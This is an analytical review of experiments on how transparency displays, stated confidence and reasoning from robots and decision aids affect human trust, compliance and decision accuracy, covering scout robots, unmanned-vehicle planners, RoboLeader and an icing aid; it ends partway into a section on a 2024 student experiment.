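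When the robot gave confidence figures, average trust rose from 2.99 to 5.07 and correct decisions from 69% to 85.1%, while compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%. Always following the robot's advice would have made 80% of decisions correct. The same estimation method as before suggests that cadets who saw only the verdict accepted practically all the wrong advice, and that confidence figures cut this to about 35%. Acceptance of right advice rose slightly, from about 86% to 90%. If the cadets had merely taken the figures as a sign of competence, it would be hard to explain why they trusted the robot more but obeyed it less.

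Wang's team also point out that the cadets followed 78.9% of the advice from a robot that was right 80% of the time. This match is weak evidence of calibration, because a cadet who followed 78.9% of the advice at random would have made only about 67% of decisions correctly. The better evidence is that the cadets rejected the robot's wrong advice often enough to make 85.1% of decisions correctly.

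Pynadath and colleagues examined each of the cadets' choices. Without confidence figures, nobody got all 15 decisions right in any mission. Most cadets came close to either following every verdict or never wearing protective gear. A person who always did either would go unprotected into every building that the robot wrongly called safe. With confidence figures, cadets made no mistakes in 108 of about 250 missions, which was the most common pattern.

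A cadet could use the robot's confidence figure to decide whether to wear the gear. An injury added three minutes, while putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds in total, so wearing it saved time on average if the chance of danger was above 22%. When the robot was 63% confident that a building was safe, the chance of danger by its own estimate was 37%. The cadet should therefore have worn the gear, even though the robot had called the building safe.

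Some cadets misread the robot's confidence figure. Their choices fit a rule of ignoring any verdict with less than 90% confidence, which protected them from the gunmen. But when the robot was 86% confident that one building was dangerous, they went in without gear and encountered a chemical threat. They had learned to distrust low numbers without considering that this one was the estimated probability of danger. Three other cadets never wore gear in any mission, and the researchers suspect they minded the real wait more than the simulated penalty.

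Half the robots in the experiment looked like dogs, because the researchers expected cadets to extend their trust in real dogs to them. After the first mission, however, cadets trusted the robot dogs less than the ordinary robots (an average of 3.58 against 4.39). The difference disappeared from the second mission on. Half the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms back at base, but this had no significant effect on compliance or correct decisions. Among robots that gave only a verdict, those that admitted mistakes scored slightly higher for trust (3.13 against 2.86), though the difference could be due to chance. Admitting a mistake about one building gives no information about the next, and the cadets never saw the promised improvement because each robot stayed for only one mission.

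### Feeling informed and being informed

Confidence figures gave people an exaggerated sense of how well they understood the robot. In the 2016 experiment, people who saw these figures felt they understood its decisions almost as well as people who saw the sensor readings, although a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached it. The cadets also took a test after each mission, in which they had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. With confidence figures, they felt they understood the robot better (3.65 against 2.75) but scored lower on the test on average (0.275 against 0.414, where 1 is correct).

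Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets who were given a figure stopped wondering where the advice came from, while the others had to work out what was wrong with the robot. This makes the improvement in the first group's decisions fragile. If gunmen sat in silence, the microphone would pick up nothing suspicious and the robot would report with high confidence that the building was safe. Only someone who knew about the camera's fault would have reason to doubt it. People might learn about the fault from sensor readings, but the 2016 experiment included no test that could show this.

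### Why trust rose with better decisions

If trust means expecting the robot to help people achieve their goals, the high scores in 2016 were reasonable. When the robot gave confidence figures, people succeeded in 97.1% of missions with the faulty robot and 94.7% with the faultless one, which suggests that a robot that signals its mistakes can be about as useful as one that makes none.

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, found support for this in the choices of 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.538 with the share of correct decisions but only at 0.275 with compliance. Trust was highest among people who ignored the robot's mistake and then followed its next piece of advice. Those who followed the wrong advice trusted the robot less, whether or not they followed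 its next piece of advice. Trust seems to have depended on whether people could tell when the robot was right.

The questionnaire, however, covered the robot's ability, and those scores look too high. Gurney and colleagues list 13 statements in the scale, two of them specifically about whether the camera works well. A person who gave the lowest mark on those two and the highest on the rest would average 6.08. The average with confidence figures was 6.15, so many people must have rated the broken camera too highly. The comparison is approximate, because few people in the 2016 experiment answered every item.

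Some of the participants' goodwill toward the robot may also have come from their own success. Everyone with a given version of the robot received the same advice in the same order, so any difference in their results came from their own choices. Gurney and colleagues found that, among people with the same version, each extra correct decision went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. At that rate, the five or so extra correct decisions participants made when the robot gave confidence figures would add about 0.6 points. The evidence for a similar effect on ratings of ability was weak.

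General trustfulness was a poor predictor of whether people would follow the robot's advice. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed three scout experiments in which people first answered a questionnaire about their trust in others. The answers did not predict in any of the experiments whether a person would follow the robot's first recommendation. In the third, a single long mission with 45 buildings, people who were more trusting followed less advice overall. The first choice was a better predictor, as people who followed the first recommendation later followed nearly 12 percentage points more of the rest than people who did not.

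*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) reported that simulation, in which the robot learned from its mistakes. Some people received only the robot's verdict, some also received the sensor readings behind it, and some received the readings and an account of what the robot had learned. After a mistake, for example, the robot might say that it had updated its model. People who received both the readings and the account followed more advice and made more correct decisions than the other two groups. In particular, they were more willing to go in without gear when the robot said it was safe.

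This result is weaker evidence of better judgement than the earlier ones. The robot made only five mistakes in 45 buildings, so always following its advice would have given 40 correct decisions. People averaged about 29 because they rejected a lot of good advice. Any message that made them agree more often would probably have improved their results, even if it didn't help them recognise the robot's mistakes.

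## Planning aids for teams of unmanned vehicles

A person who directs several unmanned vehicles has to judge whole plans: which vehicles to send, by which route, and whether speed matters more than fuel or secrecy. A single percentage, like the scout robot's, doesn't show which part of a plan may be wrong. Designers of planning aids have therefore tried to show more of how an aid reaches its recommendation, and many sort this information with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the model for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, which uses "agent" for any robot or program that acts with some independence, including one that only makes plans.

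### What the operator sees at each level

The model adapts Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a fighter pilot first perceives three enemy aircraft and their positions, then comprehends what their spacing and location imply about their objective, and finally projects how likely they are to attack. Chen and colleagues asked what an agent would have to show operators for them to understand it in the same three ways.

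*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, quotes messages from one experimental mission. In the mission, an agent proposes using two unmanned vehicles, an aircraft called Hawk and a road vehicle called Panther, to search for a man.

| SAT level | What the agent shows | In this mission |
|---|---|---|
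| 1 | Its goals, current state and proposed actions | Plan A sends Hawk and Panther |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both search well in poor visibility |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts | Hawk will arrive first, and Panther will move quickly on the base road |
| Uncertainty | What it doesn't know and what it has assumed | The length of the search is uncertain, and the agent assumes that it will be short |

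In the original model, uncertainty is part of level 3, but some experimenters treat it as a separate addition. Unlike with Endsley's levels, an operator can use the higher levels without the lower ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time could skip the reasoning and use only the proposed action and predicted outcome.

Chen and colleagues wrote that people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable, so they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. They also listed an outcome that hits and correct rejections don't cover, in which an operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Most experimenters exclude this possibility by offering two plans, exactly one of which is right.

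### Better choices with the same amount of agreement

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed team of vehicles with help from an agent. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight missions, Plan B was better because of information the agent had not taken into account, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in short intelligence messages before choosing a plan.

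The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose coloured wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

Bhaskara's review gives enough figures to work out how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice with each display. The other rows below are estimates based on those two rates.

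| | Plan only | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All advice accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

With the displays, people accepted the agent's advice about as often as before, but they were much better at accepting it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. A count of acceptances alone would have missed almost all of this effect. The reasons helped with both right and wrong advice, while the uncertainty information helped almost only with rejecting wrong advice. The displays therefore calibrated people's behaviour, and no other experiment with a planning aid shows this so clearly. The estimates are rough, though, because each person saw only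 three wrong recommendations per display.

An agent's stated reasoning could help an operator catch a mistake that the agent had no way of noticing. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the army's research on the model, suggests that when an agent lists the constraints behind its plan, the operator can spot one that doesn't matter. Suppose the agent recommends a boat because it is fast, but the operator has just read that the commander cares more about staying hidden. The operator can see at once that the agent has pursued the wrong goal. Without the reason, the operator would have to compare the two plans from scratch.

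Mercado and colleagues used a version of Jian's questionnaire to measure trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its suggestions. Trust in the analysis didn't change with the display, as they had expected, because everything shown was accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone. The agent was right in five missions out of eight with every display, so its reliability can't explain the increase. Participants may have been rating how useful the agent was, as they seem to have done with the scout robot. They took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload didn't rise.

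### Uncertainty on its own

In Mercado's experiment, the fullest display introduced level 3 and uncertainty together. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated them in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. IMPACT is a US defence project on agents that propose plans for many vehicles at once. Their experiment largely repeated Mercado's, with slight changes to the interface, and had students defend a simulated base. All three displays gave the agent's reasoning. The second also showed predicted outcomes, and the third showed both predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

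People performed best with the display that included uncertainty. Bhaskara reports, from an early account of the experiment, that they also accepted correct advice most often with this display and least often with reasoning alone. The early account didn't report how often people rejected wrong advice, so this result is weaker evidence than Mercado's that transparency protects against a faulty agent. Workload didn't change, but decisions took longer with the fuller displays. The 2018 review suggests that people spent the extra time reading.

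*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) concludes from two experiments with SAT displays that trust increased as levels were added, but did not increase further when uncertainty was included. If people had simply taken a fuller display as a sign of competence, trust should have kept rising with each addition. According to Bhaskara, Stowers's participants also rated the display with uncertainty lowest for usability, though the early account didn't report whether the difference was significant. That display led to the best decisions, but a designer who relied on users' preferences might well have discarded it.

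### An aid whose mistakes are on the screen

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a long series of experiments with a different task, and their results are less encouraging. A program called the Recommender advises which of two vehicles to send on a mission. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover it, each with a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, and a condition on a vehicle's path changes one of its scores.

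The simpler display shows how much weight the Recommender gives to each factor. The fuller one also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each factor and compares their scores with a pair of bars. Above the bars, it shows which map conditions the Recommender took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. The fuller display covers all three levels of the SAT model but doesn't include uncertainty.

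When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has either missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. For example, vehicle 1 might take 34 minutes, including 14 for a storm on its path, while vehicle 2 would take 28. Travel time has a weight of 80%, so it determines the recommendation. If the Recommender misses the storm, it shows a bar of 20 for vehicle 1 and a bar of 28 for vehicle 2, and recommends vehicle 1. An operator who compares the bars with the map will notice that the storm has no symbol above vehicle 1's bar, but to an operator who looks only at the bars, vehicle 1 will seem clearly better.

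Operators also can't reject every plan that contains an error, because the researchers included a mistake in a tenth of the missions with correct advice that was too small to change which vehicle was better.

### More sensitivity, and more agreement

Tatasciore's team reported in 2023 that people with fuller displays were better at telling right advice from wrong, but were also more inclined to agree with the advice. In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, repeated the comparison with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The fuller display again improved accuracy, and it raised trust, but it didn't make up for the harm done by the shorter time limit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that in both experiments the gain in discrimination (d′) came more from accepting right advice than from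 rejecting wrong advice.

Bhaskara and co-workers had found a worse result in 2021 with a similar task. Fuller displays made people more inclined to accept advice (c shifted towards acceptance), less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong (d′ fell). This is clearly inflation. The 2023 and 2024 experiments are harder to classify. People did use the displays to make better choices, so they weren't just reacting to an impressive screen, but the displays helped them little when the aid was wrong.

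Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two further experiments with an aid that was right 80% of the time. In the first, 73 students accepted 88% of correct advice with the simpler display and 92% with the fuller one. Sensitivity and the rejection of wrong advice didn't change significantly, but response bias (c) shifted toward accepting advice, from −0.30 to −0.48. In the second experiment, with 88 students, the fuller display again raised acceptance of correct advice, and neither sensitivity nor the rejection of wrong advice changed significantly overall.

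Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the team's experiments, including these two. On average, the fuller display increased trust, acceptance of right advice and sensitivity (d′), and it shifted response bias (c) towards agreement. It did not increase rejection of wrong advice.

Whether such a shift is overtrust depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first 2025 experiment, the acceptance rates and c imply a d′ of about 1.8. With advice that is right 80% of the time and two equally harmful kinds of error, the best cut-off is then about −0.8. By that standard, people were too sceptical with either display, but less so with the fuller one. If accepting a wrong plan does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best cut-off is about −0.2, and the fuller display moved people further from it.

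The 2025 experiments also tested whether people would use the details better if they had asked for them. In one block of missions, participants could choose between the simpler and the fuller display each time. They chose the fuller one in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although this didn't make them wait longer. In the first experiment, they mostly chose it for missions they rated as difficult. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Having the choice didn't make people any better at using the advice than a fixed display did, but in the second experiment it led them to trust the aid slightly more than they did with the simpler display.

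### A reliable aid and an unreliable one

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), about half of the 193 participants worked with an aid that was right 65% of the time, and the rest with one that was right 90% of the time. Within each group, some people saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them. Each person completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each.

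Gegoff and colleagues asked participants to choose a plan and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. They counted a hit only if someone accepted a right plan and judged the information correctly. A person who accepted everything without looking would therefore not score a hit when a right plan rested on a faulty calculation. This makes it harder to mistake blind agreement for good judgement, but their hit rates aren't comparable with those of the other experiments as a result.

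People who saw only the final scores used the unreliable aid's correct advice less often than the reliable aid's. This difference disappeared for people who also saw the calculations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that these people also rejected more of the unreliable aid's wrong advice. With the reliable aid, however, seeing the calculations did not reduce how often people followed wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people had stopped checking an aid that was nearly always right. If so, operators who have learned to rely on an aid most need a warning but benefit least from this kind of display, because they no longer look at the evidence against the aid's advice.

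### Why similar tasks gave opposite answers

Much of the disagreement may come from how much checking each display required. Both displays looked different when the advice was wrong. Mercado's agent gave accurate reasons for a plan that didn't suit the mission, and participants had just read the facts it lacked, so they only had to notice the mismatch. In the Australian task, the Recommender's reasons were themselves wrong but looked sound, and people could see the difference only by comparing the reasons with the map.

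People also had more reason to check some aids than others. Mercado's agent was wrong in almost four missions out of ten. An operator with Gegoff's 90% reliable aid would have had to check at least ten missions, on average, to catch one wrong plan. This fits the finding that fuller displays led people to reject more wrong advice from a 65% reliable aid but not from a 90% reliable one.

Lack of time seems to be only part of the problem. Tatasciore and Loft's participants did worse with 12 seconds than with 25, whichever display they had. But Gegoff's participants had a full minute, and the calculations still didn't stop them from misusing the reliable aid. Lack of practice may have played a part in the 2025 experiments. In the second, the fuller display made no difference in people's first block of missions, but in the last block, people with the fuller display had a higher d′ than people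 with the simpler one.

The displays also differed in content. In Mercado's experiment, operators improved most at rejecting wrong advice when the agent disclosed its uncertainty, and the Recommender's fuller display had no such disclosure. An operator who reads that fog may affect speed knows which part of the plan to check. A general label may be less useful, since the 2024 experiment with 131 students found no overall benefit from marking each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

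The recommendation itself may discourage people from checking the information that comes with it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff's team gave people the same kinds of information with and without a recommended vehicle. People were worse at judging whether the information was accurate when they also saw a recommendation, which suggests that they examined it less closely. However, they chose the right vehicle more often and more quickly with a recommendation, and extra information significantly improved their choices only when they had one. Removing the recommendation would make operators more attentive, but their decisions would be slower and less accurate.

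## A convoy adviser and a squad robot that make mistakes

More information about an agent's reasoning can make people's decisions worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army experiments with RoboLeader, a program that helps an operator guide a convoy of three vehicles: the operator's own, a driverless ground vehicle and a drone. When the convoy nears a possible hazard, RoboLeader recommends a detour, and the operator accepts it or stays on the planned route. In the first experiment, a few words of explanation prevented most wrong acceptances, but adding one more piece of information brought many of them back.

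### A reason, and the age of the report behind it

Sixty people, recruited through a university in Florida, each completed three simulated missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six recommendations per mission, and two of them were wrong. An icon on the map marked each possible hazard on the planned route, and a commander reported by text message whether the hazard was real or had cleared. Operators also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions. Their only information about the detour was the experimenters' assurance that it was at least as safe as the planned route.

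One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog or a possible roadside bomb. The third group saw the reason and how many hours old the report behind it was, such as one, four or six.

The table covers both experiments. The values of d′ and c are rough estimates from the group averages.

| What operators saw | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 | Right advice rejected, of 12 | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | Trust (12–84) |
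|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | | |
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | | |
| Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
| With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 51.8 |
| With reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 52.0 |

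In the first experiment, operators who saw the reason for a recommendation rejected 81% of wrong advice, compared with 46% for those who saw only the recommendation. The two groups accepted similar shares of right advice (91% with the reason and 93% without). The Australian experiments usually found the reverse, with fuller displays leading people to accept more right advice but seldom to reject more wrong advice.

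RoboLeader's reason gave operators almost no new information, since the map already marked the hazard with an icon and the commander's messages contained everything they needed to choose the route. But the reason appeared in a window directly above those messages. An operator who read "dense fog" in one window and a message that the fog had lifted in the other could see at once that RoboLeader's information was out of date. Without the reason, an operator had to remember to connect the icon with the message. This may be why such a short explanation helped so much. Mercado's participants could check their agent's reasons in much the same way.

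### Why the age did harm

Operators who also saw the age of the report accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity, since they had told operators what the age meant but not how to use it. Suppose RoboLeader warns of fog based on an hour-old report, but the commander has said that the fog has cleared. One operator may think the report is fresh and trust RoboLeader over the commander. Another may think an hour is long enough for the fog to lift.

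The spread of results fits this explanation: if people had to invent their own rule for using the age, some would have found a harmless rule and others a bad one. Six people in this group got all 18 decisions right, as many as in the other two groups combined. Two others accepted every wrong recommendation, which nobody did in the group that saw only the reason.

Before the experiment, Wright's team had predicted that showing the age as well as the reason would overload people. The evidence for overload is weaker. The message was only slightly longer, and the simulation paused while operators chose, though they could still have missed an earlier message from the commander. Those who saw the age reported less time pressure than those who saw only the reason (46 against 62 on a scale up to 100) and less frustration (34 against 49), although neither difference was significant after correcting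 for the number of comparisons. They also answered questions about their surroundings better. Wright and colleagues suspect that they paid more attention to the surroundings at the expense of the route.

Operators may also have accepted advice out of caution. They believed that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so they risked an unnecessary detour if they accepted wrong advice but could drive into a bomb if they rejected right advice. Anyone who was unsure what to make of the age had good reason to accept. The experimenters counted both errors equally, but given what operators believed, it may have been sensible to lean strongly towards accepting. If so, the reason would have helped by making operators sure enough to stay on the planned route.

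An experimenter could test these explanations by telling one group how to use a report's age, for instance that the commander's word always overrides an older report. This rule should eliminate the harm if ambiguity caused it, but should not help if overload did.

### What trust and decision times add

The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least. Its average trust score was significantly lower than that of the group that saw the age, but not significantly lower than that of the group that saw no reason. It also rated RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did. With the scout robot, by contrast, confidence figures improved decisions and raised trust. Low confidence figures showed people when the scout's verdict might be wrong, which made the robot more useful. RoboLeader gave no such warning, but its reason let people notice an error they might otherwise have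 missed.

Trust scores alone can't show whether operators' trust was calibrated, but the lower score among those who saw only the reason is consistent with their having noticed more of RoboLeader's mistakes.

Wright's team call any acceptance of wrong advice complacent, meaning that the operator failed to check it. They also measured how long people took to decide, reasoning that a complacent person decides quickly. The average time for wrong recommendations was between 7 and 8 seconds in every group, with no significant differences. Operators who saw only the reason took about 6 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation, while those in the other groups took about 8, roughly as long as they took to reject one. The mistakes of people who saw the age therefore look more like misjudgements than carelessness, which supports the idea that the age confused them.

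### When operators could compare the routes

In the second experiment, another 60 people saw a map with one possible hazard on the planned route and two on the detour. RoboLeader's reason now listed all three hazards and whether each had carried high, medium or low weight in its recommendation. The third group again saw the age of each report.

Access to reasons made no significant difference to how much wrong advice people accepted, how many routes they chose correctly or how much they trusted RoboLeader. Even without a reason, operators accepted only a sixth of the wrong advice, compared with more than half in the first experiment. But they also rejected almost a third of the right advice, up from 7%. Knowing about hazards on the detour had made them warier of RoboLeader's advice, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about the same in both experiments.

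Wright and colleagues offer an explanation from research on choice. Operators had to decide whether to reject the detour, and they had two facts about it but only one about the planned route, so they had more information on which to base a rejection. Visible hazards on the detour may also have made operators doubt that it was the safer option. For reasons like these, Wright and colleagues warn against treating the two experiments as a clean comparison of less information with more.

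The reasons were also harder to check in the second experiment. In the first, operators could compare one claimed hazard with what the commander had said about it. In the second, they had to weigh three hazards on two routes. RoboLeader's list repeated what the icons showed and added its own weights, but operators had nothing to compare those weights with when judging, for example, whether a possible sniper should count for more than fog. People who saw reasons spent about 12 seconds on wrong recommendations, more than 4 seconds longer than in the first experiment, and chose fewer routes correctly.

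As before, operators who saw the ages accepted more wrong recommendations (1.50 compared with 0.90), though this time the difference could be due to chance. They also spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds (40 compared with 48), a difference just short of statistical significance. Overload is more plausible here, since a message could contain three hazards, three weights and three ages.

### Who benefited from the reasons

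Before both experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, in which a high score is meant to indicate a tendency to complacency. In the second experiment, high and low scorers rejected about the same amount of wrong advice when they saw no reasons. Among operators who saw reasons, with or without the ages, low scorers rejected significantly more than high scorers. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* interprets this as a sign that the reasons harmed complacency-prone people rather than helped the others.

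The questionnaire may not have measured complacency. People who are too ready to trust machines should accept advice whether it is right or wrong. But the operators rated as complacent in the second experiment also rejected more right advice, and they trusted RoboLeader less. They seem to have been worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and perhaps less interested in the task.

People with better working memory also accepted less wrong advice, and people with a better sense of direction chose more routes correctly. Both abilities should help someone combine a map, a list of hazards and a stream of messages. In the first experiment, neither working memory nor the complacency questionnaire predicted how much wrong advice people rejected, which fits the simpler check they had to make. But Wright's team tested many such relationships in groups of 20, and only five people in the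 second experiment's reason group had low complacency scores. The pattern needs to be replicated before designers tailor displays to it.

### A robot that people could only watch

The army also studied transparency in the Autonomous Squad Member, a small simulated ground robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Unlike RoboLeader, it chooses its own actions, such as going around an obstacle or seeking cover. In these experiments, people watched the robot and answered questions about it, but had no advice to accept or reject.

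In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students follow the robot on a map. The simplest display showed the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second added areas that could help or hinder it, such as rough ground or enemy shelling, which let people see why its resources were falling. The third added its predicted state at the end and faded the areas it was uncertain about. The researchers measured trust before and after with a version of Jian's questionnaire. Average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 with the second display and fell slightly with the other two.

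This is weak evidence that reasons build trust. The change in trust differed significantly across the three displays, but follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two of them. Schaefer's robot questionnaire, given to the same people, showed no such effect. The group with the fullest display had also started with the highest trust, so its trust had less room to rise.

A second experiment, described in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (2017), had 60 people watch for threats while monitoring the robot. Each person used four displays, so differences between groups could not distort the result. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people trusted the robot most when it showed predicted outcomes as well as its goals and reasons. They also understood its reasoning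 better and predicted its next state more accurately. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. Boyce's study could not separate the effects of predictions and uncertainty because its fullest display introduced both together.

Neither experiment compared a reliable robot with an unreliable one. Higher trust could therefore have been an improvement or a mistake.

### Reliability against transparency

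Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied both the robot's transparency and its reliability. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot cross a training course. Sometimes the robot misunderstood an event and acted wrongly. The soldiers always responded correctly, so participants could spot the robot's mistakes by comparing its actions with the soldiers'.

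Reliability affected people's trust and their opinion of the robot more than transparency did. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that after seeing an error, people rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in those ratings than people who had seen no error. They also found the unreliable robot less likable, less intelligent and less safe. Greater transparency raised trust only in the robot's ability to collect or filter information.

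A lasting drop in trust is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a robot is and considers every level of reliability equally likely. The best estimate of its chance of acting correctly next time is then:

(correct actions + 1) / (all actions + 2)

After ten correct actions, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. If one of the ten was wrong, it is 10/12, or 83%. After ten more correct actions, the estimates are 95% and 91%, so the single error still lowers the estimate. The uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, is also about a third larger for the robot that erred, and it stays larger after the extra ten actions. A perfectly rational observer would therefore lower their ratings, raise them again slowly and be less confident in them, as the participants did. To show that the participants overreacted, an experimenter would have to compare the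 size of the drop in ratings with the robot's actual error rate.

### Can transparency help after a failure?

The comparison was unlikely to show much effect of transparency, because both versions of the robot were transparent. According to the Army Research Laboratory, both explained the robot's actions, the reasons behind them and the expected outcome. The more transparent version also explained the logic underlying its decisions. People didn't need an explanation to notice the robot's mistakes, and they could not prevent more of them.

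A robot's record shows how often it fails, and once people have watched it fail, explaining its logic gives them little reason to forget that. But an explanation can still help them judge whether it is failing now. RoboLeader's operators already knew it was imperfect, yet giving them a reason they could check cut their acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 19%. Confidence figures also helped people who worked with the faulty scout robot, but not those who worked with the faultless one.

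The squad robot's explanations would have needed to pass the same test. If the robot misidentified an event, its reasoning could still be sound given that mistake. To catch the error, an observer would have to compare the robot's description of the event with what the soldiers were doing, much as RoboLeader's operators could compare its stated hazard with the commander's message. Trust scores alone can't show whether anyone made this comparison. An observer who could stop the robot might trust it no more after reading its reasoning, yet become much better at choosing when to intervene.

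## Robots that say how sure they are

A person who can overrule a robot has to judge how likely the robot is to be wrong, and the robot can help by stating how sure it is. People had to check RoboLeader's reasons against the commander's messages, but when a robot states its confidence, they only have to decide whether that confidence is high enough.

### How much confidence is enough

Suppose accepting wrong advice costs W, rejecting right advice costs R, and the advice is right with probability p. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is cheaper when:

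p > W / (W + R)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, a person should follow a robot's advice when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful, the threshold is 83%. A person who hears that a robot is "78% confident" should therefore follow it in the first case and overrule it in the second. A recommendation without a percentage can't suit both cases unless the robot has information about how harmful each error would be. A percentage lets the person take those harms into account.

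Stating confidence helps people calibrate their trust only if the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an overconfident robot makes 200 recommendations. It reports 95% confidence in 100 of them, but only 85 are right. It reports 85% confidence in the other 100, but only 55 are right. If accepting wrong advice loses 5 points and rejecting right advice loses 1, accepting is the better choice only when the advice has more than an 83% chance of being right.

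| What the person accepts | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as the stated figures suggest | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Only the "95%" recommendations | 15 | 55 | 130 |
| Nothing | 0 | 140 | 140 |

A person who believes the figures does more than twice as badly as one who rejects everything. The figures are still useful, because the robot is right more often when it states the higher one. Someone who has learned from experience that the robot is right only slightly more than half the time when it says "85%" can get the best result in the table.

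A robot that is right 70% of the time and says "70%" every time has the opposite weakness. Its figure is accurate, but because it never changes, even experienced users can't use it to tell when the robot is more likely to be wrong.

### Pilots in icing conditions

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an early test of updated confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a graph of its current confidence.

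The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is better evidence of calibration than the drop in stalls, which could have happened simply because the graph made pilots warier of the aid.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a review of the experiment, reports that pilots commonly said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right, and treats this as a problem of disuse. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, compared with 89% when it was high. By the threshold rule, a pilot with no other evidence should accept advice with a 25% chance of being right only if rejecting right advice does more than three times as much harm as accepting wrong advice. Unless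 the difference in harm was that large, it was sensible to reject all low-confidence advice.

### Confidence labels that students followed without benefit

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports the 2024 experiment with 131 students, which tested confidence information together with the Recommender's displays of its calculations. Each student chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, half with the simpler display and half with the fuller one. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and found out afterwards whether the advice had been right.

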